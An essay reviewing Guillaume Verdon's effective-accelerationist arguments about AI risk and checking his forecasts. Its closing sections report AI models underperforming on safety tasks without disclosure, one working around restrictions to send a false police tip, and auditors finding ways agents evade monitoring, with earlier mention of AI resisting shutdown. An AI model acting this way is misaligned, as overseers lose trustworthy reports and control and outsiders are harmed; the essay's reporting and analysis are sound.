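# Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"): his claims about AI and how they have held up

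## Who is Guillaume Verdon, and what does effective accelerationism claim?

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur who worked on quantum machine learning at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and now runs Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. He also posts on X as @BasedBeffJezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Under that name he co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters believe that faster technological growth, including in AI, is good and that nobody should slow it down. Both the company and the movement grew out of his interest in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and many of his arguments about AI start from it.

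### From black holes to chips

Verdon comes from Montreal and studied mathematics and physics at McGill University. He took a master's degree at the University of Waterloo in 2017, with a thesis on a way of measuring the vacuum in one place and using the result to extract a little energy in another. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he says he had wanted to find the few equations that describe the whole universe and worked on black holes and cosmology, but then lost faith in the project. He says he decided that machines that could perceive and predict nature would get further than physicists with pen and paper.

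That took him into quantum machine learning. A quantum computer works with superpositions, blends of several states at once, which an ordinary computer often needs exponentially more resources to represent. Verdon hoped to train quantum models to represent quantum systems, such as the electrons in a molecule. One of his first papers in the field adapted backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to a quantum computer. The computer holds a superposition of many possible parameter settings. It runs the network forward, applies a kick in proportion to the error, and runs the computation backwards so that a share of the kick reaches every parameter. The parameters then move like a quantum particle across a landscape whose height represents the error, and can in principle tunnel through hills that would trap ordinary training. Verdon told Fridman that such algorithms would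 take enormous resources to run on the quantum computers then planned.

TensorFlow Quantum, a more practical project, is a software library that joins short quantum programs to ordinary neural networks and trains both together, adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce the error. Verdon and a few others started it at Waterloo, and Google released it in 2020. One of his collaborators, Trevor McCourt, later co-founded Extropic with him.

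By then Verdon was at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, and growing impatient. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the timelines for useful quantum computers were "starting to look like nuclear fusion". The obstacle was noise, the random disturbance that leaks into a quantum computer from its surroundings. Constantly removing it takes great effort. Yet at the scale of proteins and gases, heat makes everything jitter, and living things still work well. Verdon came to think that a computer could use the jitter. He quit, moved back in with his parents, bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors and founded Extropic on that idea in 2022.

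### The account and the man behind it

Verdon started the anonymous account to try applying the same physics to society and economics without being constrained by his employer or his reputation. The earliest known reference to e/acc is a newsletter that Jezos and three other pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. In a live audio discussion in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled meeting his co-founder, the still anonymous @bayeslord, in audio rooms on Twitter. He said they talked about the meaning of life and bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex". In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he said the follow-up post with the movement's principles dates from around the time he was founding his company. Well-known investors took up the movement, including Marc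 Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

On 1 December 2023 Forbes published "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?", which identified Verdon as Jezos. Few people had known of the link before, according to Fortune (2023). The Forbes reporters had matched biographical details, and by Verdon's account they went through company filings and his private Facebook page. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the voice in his recorded talks with Jezos's voice in online audio and found that they matched. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos when the reporters contacted his investors, and later said "they had me cornered". According to Studio Dirt, he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the algorithms rewarded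 his online intensity.

Verdon thinks the article did harm. He had wanted readers to judge his ideas apart from his job and record, and he believes pseudonyms protect people who criticise the powerful. He argued that once AI companies and governments know who he is, they know where to apply pressure. Forbes said naming him was in the public interest. Pirate Wires scoffed at that because his startup was at an early stage and his account had 50,000 followers. But follower count is a poor measure of influence for an account with admirers like Andreessen. Verdon was also campaigning against AI regulation while building an AI hardware company, which was a plainer reason to name him. He has since argued his case openly, including in a debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy.

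### What the movement wants

Fridman read the movement's goals aloud to Verdon from one of its posts on Substack, the newsletter platform. There are four, and the post treats them as interdependent:

- increase the energy that humanity can harness, in the near term almost certainly with nuclear fission;
- increase human flourishing through policies that favour population growth and economic growth;
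- create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability;
- develop transport to other planets and other stars.

Energy comes first because Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, a Type II as much as its star gives off, and a Type III as much as a galaxy gives off. Humanity is still far short of Type I, since it uses about 20 trillion watts and the Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much in sunlight.

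Verdon contrasted this measure with the one he ascribes to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that counts advanced AI among the main threats to humanity. He told Fridman that both camps want to do good but differ over the "loss function", the quantity that a training process tries to minimise. He said EA counts "hedons", units of pleasure, and that a civilisation optimising for them may end up worrying about the pain of farmed shrimp, or wiring its brains for bliss and decaying. He said money is no better, because the value of a currency changes, while energy is objective and offers few ways to cheat.

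This is unfair to EA, which has no official theory of value and has spent a great deal of money on preventing malaria deaths. It also overrates energy use as a measure, since a country could climb the Kardashev scale by burning its gas in open fields.

Effective accelerationism and effective altruism (EA) differ more sharply over methods. "Giving money to charity is a waste", Jezos wrote in a post that Mother Jones quotes. He argued that a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and advised people to invest in startups. He also told Fridman that EA had become a cover for acquiring money and power, and that competition between self-interested parties is safer than trusting well-meaning ones. Émile Torres, a philosopher who dislikes both movements, writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two would sit about an inch apart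 on a five-foot map of ideologies, because their pictures of the future are nearly the same. Verdon gave that reading some support when he appealed to a responsibility towards the many future humans a larger civilisation could sustain, an argument also familiar among effective altruists.

### The argument from thermodynamics

E/acc differs from ordinary enthusiasm for technology in claiming that physics supports it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) lays out the reasoning, which starts from a real result.

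Take a small system in surroundings at temperature T, drive it with some outside source of energy, and follow it along one particular path from one state to another. On the way it gives off heat Q. In the late 1990s the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how likely that path is compared with its exact reverse, the film played backwards with the driving reversed too:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

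Here k is Boltzmann's constant, kT is about the energy of a single random thermal jostle, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. A path that gives off ten times kT is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. For a burning match, the ratio is so large that we never see the process reverse.

Jezos and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs three related results together. The muddle over the name matters less than what they take from it. The universe, they write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy, or disorder. But Crooks's formula relates a path to its own reverse. To compare two different futures, A and B, from the same starting point, one has to divide one ratio by the other:

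P(A) / P(B) = exp((Q(A) − Q(B)) / kT) × P(A reversed) / P(B reversed)

Verdon is right that the path that gives off more heat has an exponential advantage, but the second factor can be small enough to cancel it. Most wooden houses stay standing, even though burning down would release far more heat, because a fire needs something to start it. It is established physics that giving off heat makes a change hard to undo, but it does not follow that the most dissipative future is usually the one that happens.

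To get closer to that, e/acc needs dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate more energy. On this account, the parts of a driven system rearrange at random. Occasionally the system reaches an arrangement that absorbs a lot of energy from the source, uses it to get over some barrier, and releases it as heat. That step is then hard to reverse, and such steps accumulate over time. England offered this as a possible route from lifeless matter to life. It remains a hypothesis about when driven matter behaves this way, and nobody has shown that life began this way. Verdon told Fridman that he was a proponent of the hypothesis.

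The founders argue that evolution is a special case of this principle, because replication spreads energy-consuming matter. They see intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation. In their account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that moves resources to the useful meta-organisms. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness, and conclude that regulation slows a civilisation's adaptation by suppressing variety.

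This part of the argument is no longer physics, and its link to England's hypothesis is an analogy. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences in breeding populations, and how far it applies to firms is an open question in economics that thermodynamics cannot settle. A commenter who works with thermodynamics wrote under the LessWrong forum post *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* that the second law could not support a social mission "without invoking pseudoscience or hipster analogies". That criticism is too harsh on the argument's opening steps, which use more than the second law, but about right for the later ones.

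Jezos and bayeslord hold that societies are too chaotic for any central planner to predict or steer. If so, it is hard to see how they can be confident that acceleration leads to a greater civilisation. Verdon answers that when prediction fails, the laws of physics are the only guide left, so his argument again depends entirely on the analogy with physics.

Verdon then concludes that people *should* accelerate. He was open with Fridman about the basis for this, saying the core thesis is that the adaptation which produced us "is good and we should keep it going". That is a value judgement, and the physics described above could all be true even if one rejected it.

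### Likely is not the same as good

Critics attacked this gap immediately. One reader replied to the founding post with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because, in the founders' phrase, it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. Tumours are natural too, and people fight them. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argues that the same reasoning is politically dangerous, because an imperative treated as inevitable can override human dignity.

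Fridman raised a mild form of the worry when he asked Verdon whether people should distrust any single equation for human life. Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. He added that his claim is statistical and does not determine what any one person does. The comparison only weakly supports his case, because engineers obey gravity and still build aircraft, and gravity gives no one a reason to prefer falling. If growth were like gravity, it would also need no movement to promote it. Verdon replies with "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely, so that pessimism does damage and optimism helps. This is plausible as psychology, but it makes the outcome depend on persuasion. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune, thought the contempt in this style of futurism would turn people against growth.

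Verdon has a better answer that relies little on thermodynamics. He told Fridman that growing societies cooperate more, because shrinking ones have to fight over how to divide what they have, and that societies that refuse to grow get left behind. These are ordinary claims about economics and history that a person could weigh, and they appeal to things people already value.

### Growth without people

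Even if growth is good, it could happen without humans. A civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity could use far more energy than humans do, and by Verdon's measure it would count as progress. The founding post does little to rule this out. It professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and predicts that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist in it.

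Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could drive humans extinct. Verdon agreed that AI is evolving but disagreed about the direction. He said companies keep running the models that people find useful, so the market selects for AI that serves humans, much as people bred wolves into dogs. He also expects humans to augment themselves with AI, and thinks the combination will be strong enough that pure AI need not displace it. The dog comparison holds as long as humans do the choosing. Hendrycks is concerned with what happens afterwards, when AI systems run firms and buy from one another, and Verdon's reply did not address that case.

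A second reply is secondhand. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong post, reports that Verdon does not expect a murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. If so, he values something besides energy, which is to his credit but hard to reconcile with the claim that energy is the objective measure. Valuing consciousness also does not protect humans in particular. Jezos and bayeslord suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition. On those assumptions, a world of machines without people would be full of consciousness. The programme's goal of human flourishing does exclude that outcome, but the goal is an addition to the energy measure and cannot be derived from it.

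### p(doom) and fast takeoff

Arguments between e/acc and its opponents often involve p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills all or most humans, or causes a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because one person may mean this century and another any time after AGI exists. Verdon has declined to give an estimate.

A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI over days to months. Those who expect one usually argue that AI able to do AI research could improve its successor, which would improve the next one even faster. Verdon doubts this will happen, and much of his case depends on his being right. Customers can tame AI through what they buy, as people bred wolves into dogs, but only over many generations of products, with time to notice a bad one and stop buying it. A takeoff lasting weeks would not give them that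 time.

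## What does he say about the chance that AI destroys humanity?

Almost an hour into the Lex Fridman Podcast episode of 29 December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI destroying humanity. Verdon called it "a very sloppy calculation", spent three minutes explaining what is wrong with it and said, "I don't have a p(doom)". He is not known to have given a number before or since. In June 2026 he talked for more than an hour and a half with the physicist Steve Hsu and two film-makers on the podcast Manifold. He spent much of that time arguing against people who fear AI, but nobody gave a number or asked for one.

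Anyone who says that Verdon has a low p(doom) is inferring it from his arguments. Two of his remarks make that inference natural, but both only compare likelihoods. He told Fridman that AI-assisted tyranny has "a much higher likelihood" than scenarios out of the Terminator films, and he told Hsu that people would make AI doom much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. If Verdon gave tyranny a 40% chance, for example, he could give extinction a 5% chance and still call it much less likely.

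Refusing to give a number doesn't show that someone is unworried. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI, also dislike giving one, as they say in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website.

It is also unclear what Verdon would count as doom. He told Hsu that humans who stay biological and never change will "progressively become low fitness and die out". He expects others to alter their genes with AI's help or merge with machines, and said he was at peace with all of these paths. Someone who wants humans to go on roughly as they are might call that doom, even if it took centuries and involved no killing.

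### Are the estimators just frightened?

Verdon thinks people base their estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI destroys humanity, on a biased sample of possible futures. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a proper estimate would weight every possible future by its probability. Nobody can do that, so people rely on the futures that come to mind. He thinks evolution has biased people toward frightening ones, because ancestors who worried about danger survived, and that neurotic people have this bias most strongly.

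He is surely right that the numbers are imprecise. They can depend heavily on how the risk is defined. The campaign group PauseAI lists many estimates, including two from a single study in which experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%.

The bias would have to be enormous to support Verdon's conclusion, though. Suppose disasters come to mind four times as easily as they should, relative to good outcomes, and someone with this bias puts the chance of disaster at 50%. Correcting for the bias turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 1 to 4, which is 20%. To bring the same person down to 0.1%, the bias would have to be about a thousandfold. Verdon has not estimated its size. People also may not overrate every danger, since some buy houses on flood plains. And people who build AI hardware for a living have reasons to dwell on good outcomes.

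On Manifold, Verdon went further and applied his idea of hyperstition to AI doom, arguing that worrying about it helps bring it about. In one of his examples, researchers obsessed with deadly viruses explore designs close to the worst ones, and something leaks from the lab. In the other, an AI company obsessed with cyberattacks trains a model to be good at them. But in both cases the harm comes from building something dangerous, which many of the people he is arguing with want labs to stop doing.

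Verdon gave a better example later in the interview, after one of the film-makers recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given Yudkowsky some credit for the progress of AI. Verdon agreed and said that vivid warnings about human-level AI had persuaded founders that it would be a very lucrative product, and had also brought them clever recruits. This is a fair complaint about the history of the field. It shows that warnings can backfire, which could be true whether p(doom) is 1% or 90%.

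### Does chaos rule out an estimate?

Verdon's more technical objection is that civilisation is a chaotic system. In such a system, any small error in what one knows about the present grows exponentially:

error after time t = error now × exp(λt)

The rate of growth, λ, is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 1 per day, an error of 0.001 °C in today's temperature grows to 1.1 °C after a week and 22 °C after ten days, by which time the forecast is useless. A thermometer a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only seven days.

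This is a good reason to distrust anyone who describes the year 2050 in detail. But p(doom) is a probability, and probabilities can often be estimated even for chaotic systems. Anyone with old weather records can give decent odds of rain in Montreal on 4 July 2030, even though nobody can say whether it will rain that day.

Verdon anticipated this reply. He told Fridman that in some chaotic systems one cannot even estimate the probabilities, and cited Google's 2019 quantum supremacy experiment, whose simulations he had watched. In that experiment, a quantum computer ran random programs and produced strings of 53 zeros and ones. There are about nine quadrillion such strings, and Verdon argued that even the biggest supercomputer could not estimate the odds of a particular one. However, one can tell without a supercomputer that the chance of the first digit being a 1 is close to one half. Human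 extinction is more like the first digit than the whole string, because a vast number of different detailed histories would include it.

The comparison is limited because meteorologists have records and Google's physicists had equations, whereas nobody has observed what happens after a civilisation builds AGI. Verdon is right that any p(doom) rests on thin evidence, but that justifies a wide range of estimates rather than a low one. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1%, 5% and 50% has an average estimate of about 18%. Being confident that the risk is negligible would require knowing a good deal about the future.

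Verdon also joked that people who could estimate such things would be rich from trading stocks. But stocks are hard to predict partly because other traders have already acted on the same information, and a bet on human extinction never pays out. Insurers also price hurricane risk profitably without knowing where next year's hurricanes will go.

The larger problem is that Verdon often makes forecasts himself. In the same answer to Fridman he relied on his claim that physics favours growth, and in 2026 he told Manifold that he could "pretty much guarantee" that self-interested people would exploit a regime that over-centralised AI. He could defend the growth forecast by saying that a broad trend is easier to predict than a specific event such as doom. But he would then have to explain why human survival is not also a broad enough outcome to have odds. His growth forecast does not settle whether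 humans survive, since growth could continue through machines alone.

### Multiplying the steps

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks "doomers", his word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, to lay out the chain of events that would lead to one and give a probability for each step. He said that very often at least one step is physically impossible or highly unlikely.

This is an excellent discipline, and some people have accepted the challenge. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a route to AI catastrophe into six steps, multiplied their probabilities and got about a 5% chance of it happening by 2070. He later raised the figure to more than 10%.

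Still, the method tends to produce small numbers whatever the true risk is. If one route to disaster has six steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, the whole route has a probability of 1.6%. But there may be many routes, such as a stolen model, a botched military system, or a company that hands over too many decisions. With twenty independent routes of the same length and odds, the chance that at least one runs to the end is 27%. Real routes overlap. If all twenty start with the same step, such as someone building AI powerful enough to be dangerous, the total drops to 23.5%, which is still fifteen times the figure for a single route. Showing that one route is implausible therefore lowers the total very little.

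The same reasoning can be applied to a good future, which needs AI that does what its owners want, owners who want tolerable things, defences that keep up with attacks, and several other pieces of luck or skill. If there are six such steps and each has a 90% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is 53%. Verdon assumes that humanity will survive unless somebody proves otherwise, and Yudkowsky comes close to assuming extinction in the same way. Much of their disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, which multiplying probabilities cannot settle.

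### The danger he ranks first

Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is AI held by very few people, especially if the companies that control the flow of information combine with the government. They could keep AI for themselves and even convince the public that it had never existed. He thinks this is more likely than a machine revolt because it has so many precedents, and said that "when you centralize power too much, humans do horrible things". In 2026 he told Manifold that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because the stronger side could model the weaker one well enough to control it completely.

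His preferred protection is to make AI tolerant of faults, an idea he takes from quantum computing. Engineers in that field spread each piece of information over many fragile parts so that damage to one part does not destroy the information. He gave OpenAI as an example of a system without this tolerance, because a few board members had nearly brought it down a few weeks before he spoke to Fridman.

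This fear is why Verdon opposes rules that their supporters see as protection. He and Hsu reasoned that if one country restricts AI and another does not, the second pulls ahead, so restrictions have to cover the whole planet. That would take something like a world government, with power over "every ounce of compute" and every hobbyist in a basement. Such power would attract people who want it for themselves, whatever its founders intended. Verdon said he thought Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a good person, but that someone dishonest could take his company from him. Whoever ended up in charge would have the only powerful AI, and democracy would become an illusion because that AI would understand the public well enough to manufacture its consent.

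In a more modest version, large AI companies help write rules that entrench them, creating a "government backed AI cartel". Verdon is less hostile to safety measures than his reputation suggests. When Fridman read him proposals from a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, he objected to reserving a fixed share of research budgets for safety. But he had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he was happy for outside firms to audit AI products, provided those firms arose in response to customer demand.

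There is plenty of historical evidence for the last steps of the world-government argument, but the first step is much weaker. States have used treaties and inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though imperfectly, without a world government. Verdon detests the comparison with AI. He told Hsu's colleagues that nuclear weapons only destroy, while AI has so much upside that America and China would secretly break any agreement to pause. That is a serious objection to a pause, but a treaty that everyone breaks leads to a race, not a global tyranny. Weak rules might fail and strong ones might lead to tyranny, but Verdon has not shown that no rules in between would work.

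AI power can also become concentrated without safety laws. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Speaking to Manifold days after the order, Verdon took it as proof that concentrating AI power backfires, and said it would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had models of the same class. He has a point about the lack of rivals, but the order came from an administration whose deregulatory AI policy he praised in the same interview, and defeating every safety bill in Congress would not have stopped it.

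His position has softened a little. He told the film-makers that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is right. He argued that little information reaches the top of a large system, so the top should send only a few broad instructions back down, much as the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate. He allowed that some AI regulation might eventually fit this pattern, but he thought that no current proposal did and that it was best to have no regulation for now.

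### What if nobody controls the AI?

Spreading AI widely is a defence against human tyrants, but it helps much less if the AI itself slips out of control. Fridman raised this problem by asking Verdon whether AGI itself could centralise power. Verdon answered that central control works badly at scale. If 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, he said, even an AI in that job would struggle to take in the information, which is why companies have layers of managers. But an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself could use those copies as the managers.

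Verdon gave Manifold a different answer, saying that people who fear AI project human greed and aggression onto machines that have "little to no interest in self-persistence". Today's models start up with a few notes, like the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, do some work and shut down. But he allowed that people could build machines that do want to persist, and that a movement intent on unplugging them would then provoke a conflict. His remedy is for humans and machines to accommodate each other.

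Verdon therefore considers at least one path to war between humans and AI physically possible. Whether he thinks it probable depends on whether AI systems will come to protect themselves, and a few minutes earlier he had remarked that they were starting to have persistence. Having a lasting memory is different from wanting to survive, but an AI could resist shutdown just because it had a task it could not finish while switched off.

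### The debates

Verdon has argued with people who take such scenarios seriously. In September 2023, he debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 February 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk released his longer debate with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024).

Verdon and Leahy talked for about three hours and spent the first hour on more general questions, starting with whether any technology should be banned. Leahy argued that competition needs limits and that society has to enforce them. Verdon stressed growth and adaptability, and warned that too much legislation and central control make institutions rigid. The discussion moved from leaded petrol to a hypothetical method for collapsing the vacuum, which would destroy everything within reach.

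That last example is a problem for anyone who wants to spread powerful technology widely, because a balance of power does not stop a single reckless owner. If a billion people had such a device and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the chance of disaster that year would be 63%. Verdon usually answers, as he did to Manifold in 2026, that the way to counter harmful AI is to give defenders better AI. That may well work against cyberattacks, because defenders can patch their systems, but it fails against any weapon that has no defence. Nobody knows whether AI will make such weapons easy to build. Leahy and Verdon argued about the balance between offence and defence, and about publishing fighter-jet designs, but did not settle the matter.

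Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI could cause human extinction, took detailed notes. He thought that he, Leahy and Verdon had strikingly similar pictures of how the world works, and that Verdon had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. He also reported that Verdon briefly conceded that capturing energy and growing are not the only things he ultimately values. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that Verdon kept switching between modest claims, which are easy to defend, and sweeping ones, as if defending the modest claims had established the sweeping ones. Verdon's p(doom) answer follows the same pattern, moving from the modest claim that nobody can predict the future in detail to the sweeping claim that physics implies we should accelerate.

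Verdon and Leahy both said afterwards that their discussion had been good. Verdon then accused Leahy on X of grandstanding and claimed that he had called for violence. The claim about violence was unfair if Mowshowitz's account is right. He says Leahy had only made the familiar point that people can live in peace because the state keeps a monopoly on force, and that Verdon had shown no real alarm when he heard it.

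Verdon later explained the difference in tone by telling Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He chose the point furthest from the prevailing view on the spectrum between safety and unrestricted acceleration, whatever his own position was. He said he keeps his nuanced arguments for podcasts, which makes his posts a poor guide to how likely he thinks doom is.

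## Which of his predictions about AI can be checked?

Verdon's interviews are a better record of what he expects than his posts, and most of his forecasts come from his December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He gave a date for only one of those, about quantum computers. The rest describe what will happen "over time" or what markets will do. Such forecasts are hard to prove wrong, so it helps to decide what would count as correct for each one. He made several more forecasts on Manifold in June 2026.

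### Fast takeoff

Fridman asked whether a company might make a big leap in AI, keep it secret and run away with the market. Verdon answered, "I don't know if I believe in fast takeoff". He expected "one big exponential", and rejected what he called a hyperbolic singularity. Let I stand for how capable AI is, however one measures that. If AI improves at a rate proportional to I, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long:

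dI/dt = kI

If better AI speeds up research so much that the rate is proportional to I squared, growth is hyperbolic:

dI/dt = kI²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the next would take six months, and the value of I would become infinite after two years. Verdon is right that nothing physical can do that, but this doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. An exponential that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and hyperbolic growth could continue for a very long way before physical limits slowed it.

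He makes a better argument about how much data AI needs. He told Fridman that his opponents expect human-level AI to suddenly work out how to build nanobots. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to matter and thought this was "much harder than they think", because even a very clever AI needs many samples from nature or from an expensive simulation. If a project takes ten months of thinking and ten months of laboratory work, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the total from twenty months to about ten. A more intelligent AI could get it below ten months only by reducing the laboratory work.

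This applies best to chemistry, biology and machinery. AI research needs experiments too, but they run on computers, and an AI could become far better than people at hacking or persuasion without building nanobots. So the difficulty of getting experimental data is a stronger limit on how fast a superhuman AI could remake the physical world than on how fast one could appear.

The real test of Verdon's prediction will come in the year or two after AI matches the best human researchers. If AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of that point, he was wrong. For now, the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development conflicts.

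Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more computing power and organisational investment. This is close to Verdon's picture, in which success brings in more money and people and progress compounds. A few weeks later, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October report probably deserves more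 weight than a remark in an interview because it was based on an index and a count of code changes.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the opposite conclusion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress that year without the help, instead of two.

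A single exponential has a constant growth rate, so a doubled rate counts against Verdon's smooth curve, at least at one company and as far as benchmarks measure capability. The change is still far from a jump over days or months. The figures also call for caution, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to make fast progress, as the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*.

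invertedpassion nevertheless thinks that a crude form of self-improvement has begun, and the details partly support Verdon. Laboratories train AI agents in practice environments. An expert in cross-border company buyouts, say, designs a realistic workspace with documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success, and the agent attempts the job again and again. The industry that makes these environments is worth about $10 billion by the blogger's figure. Progress of this kind does need costly samples, as Verdon said. But AI agents are now improving the process of making and using them, which could bring the cost down.

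Some forecasters expect his test to come soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that poor learning abilities hold current models back, but he also expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Its arrival in 2030 would not by itself refute Verdon, since it could follow several years of gradual improvement.

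Verdon returned to the subject in a June 2026 post, in which he called AI research "computationally irreducible". This is Stephen Wolfram's term for processes that have no shortcut, such as some simple programs whose thousandth step nobody can find without running the 999 before it. If AI research works like that, even a brilliant AI couldn't skip steps, but it could run them faster or try thousands of paths at once. Some shortcuts also exist. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict the finished model's error rate on text. Verdon's post doesn't imply any particular speed of progress, so it is too vague to score.

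### Reliable AI and outside auditors

Verdon told Fridman that the market would "positively select" for AI that is reliable, safe and does what its users want. He was assuming that anyone who deploys an AI system would be liable for the damage it causes, as he thinks they should be, so businesses wouldn't buy AI they couldn't trust.

If this prediction is right, serious faults should become rarer as companies compete. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a fault that got worse. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as research to make AI more capable, but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was holding back. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a customer testing Astra on ordinary code would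 have had no reason to notice it.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two months it took to detect and report the problem "unacceptable".

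Verdon could reply that the system is working as it should. The companies found the faults and published them, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, because they could lose customers if they didn't act. But customers can only avoid faults they know about, and the Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers in this affair. Liability might cover harm to people who aren't customers if courts enforced it, so his forecast depends on the law as well as the market. The results so far are mixed.

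He also misjudged what buyers and investors would reward. He told Manifold that Anthropic was obsessed with creating a single dominant AI "even though that's not what the market wants". Five months later, the company was preparing to go public and aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio. Investors were not avoiding the company, though they may not share the aim Verdon ascribes to it.

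His forecast about auditors did better. He told Fridman that "third party auditing firms would naturally pop up", because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes an example of such work. OpenAI voluntarily gave two researchers, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to the system it used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the tests began. It now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

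But customers had little to do with these audits. METR and Redwood came out of the AI safety movement that Verdon campaigns against, and METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, nine months before he made the forecast. A company that volunteers for an audit can also decide what the public sees, as Anthropic did with its redactions.

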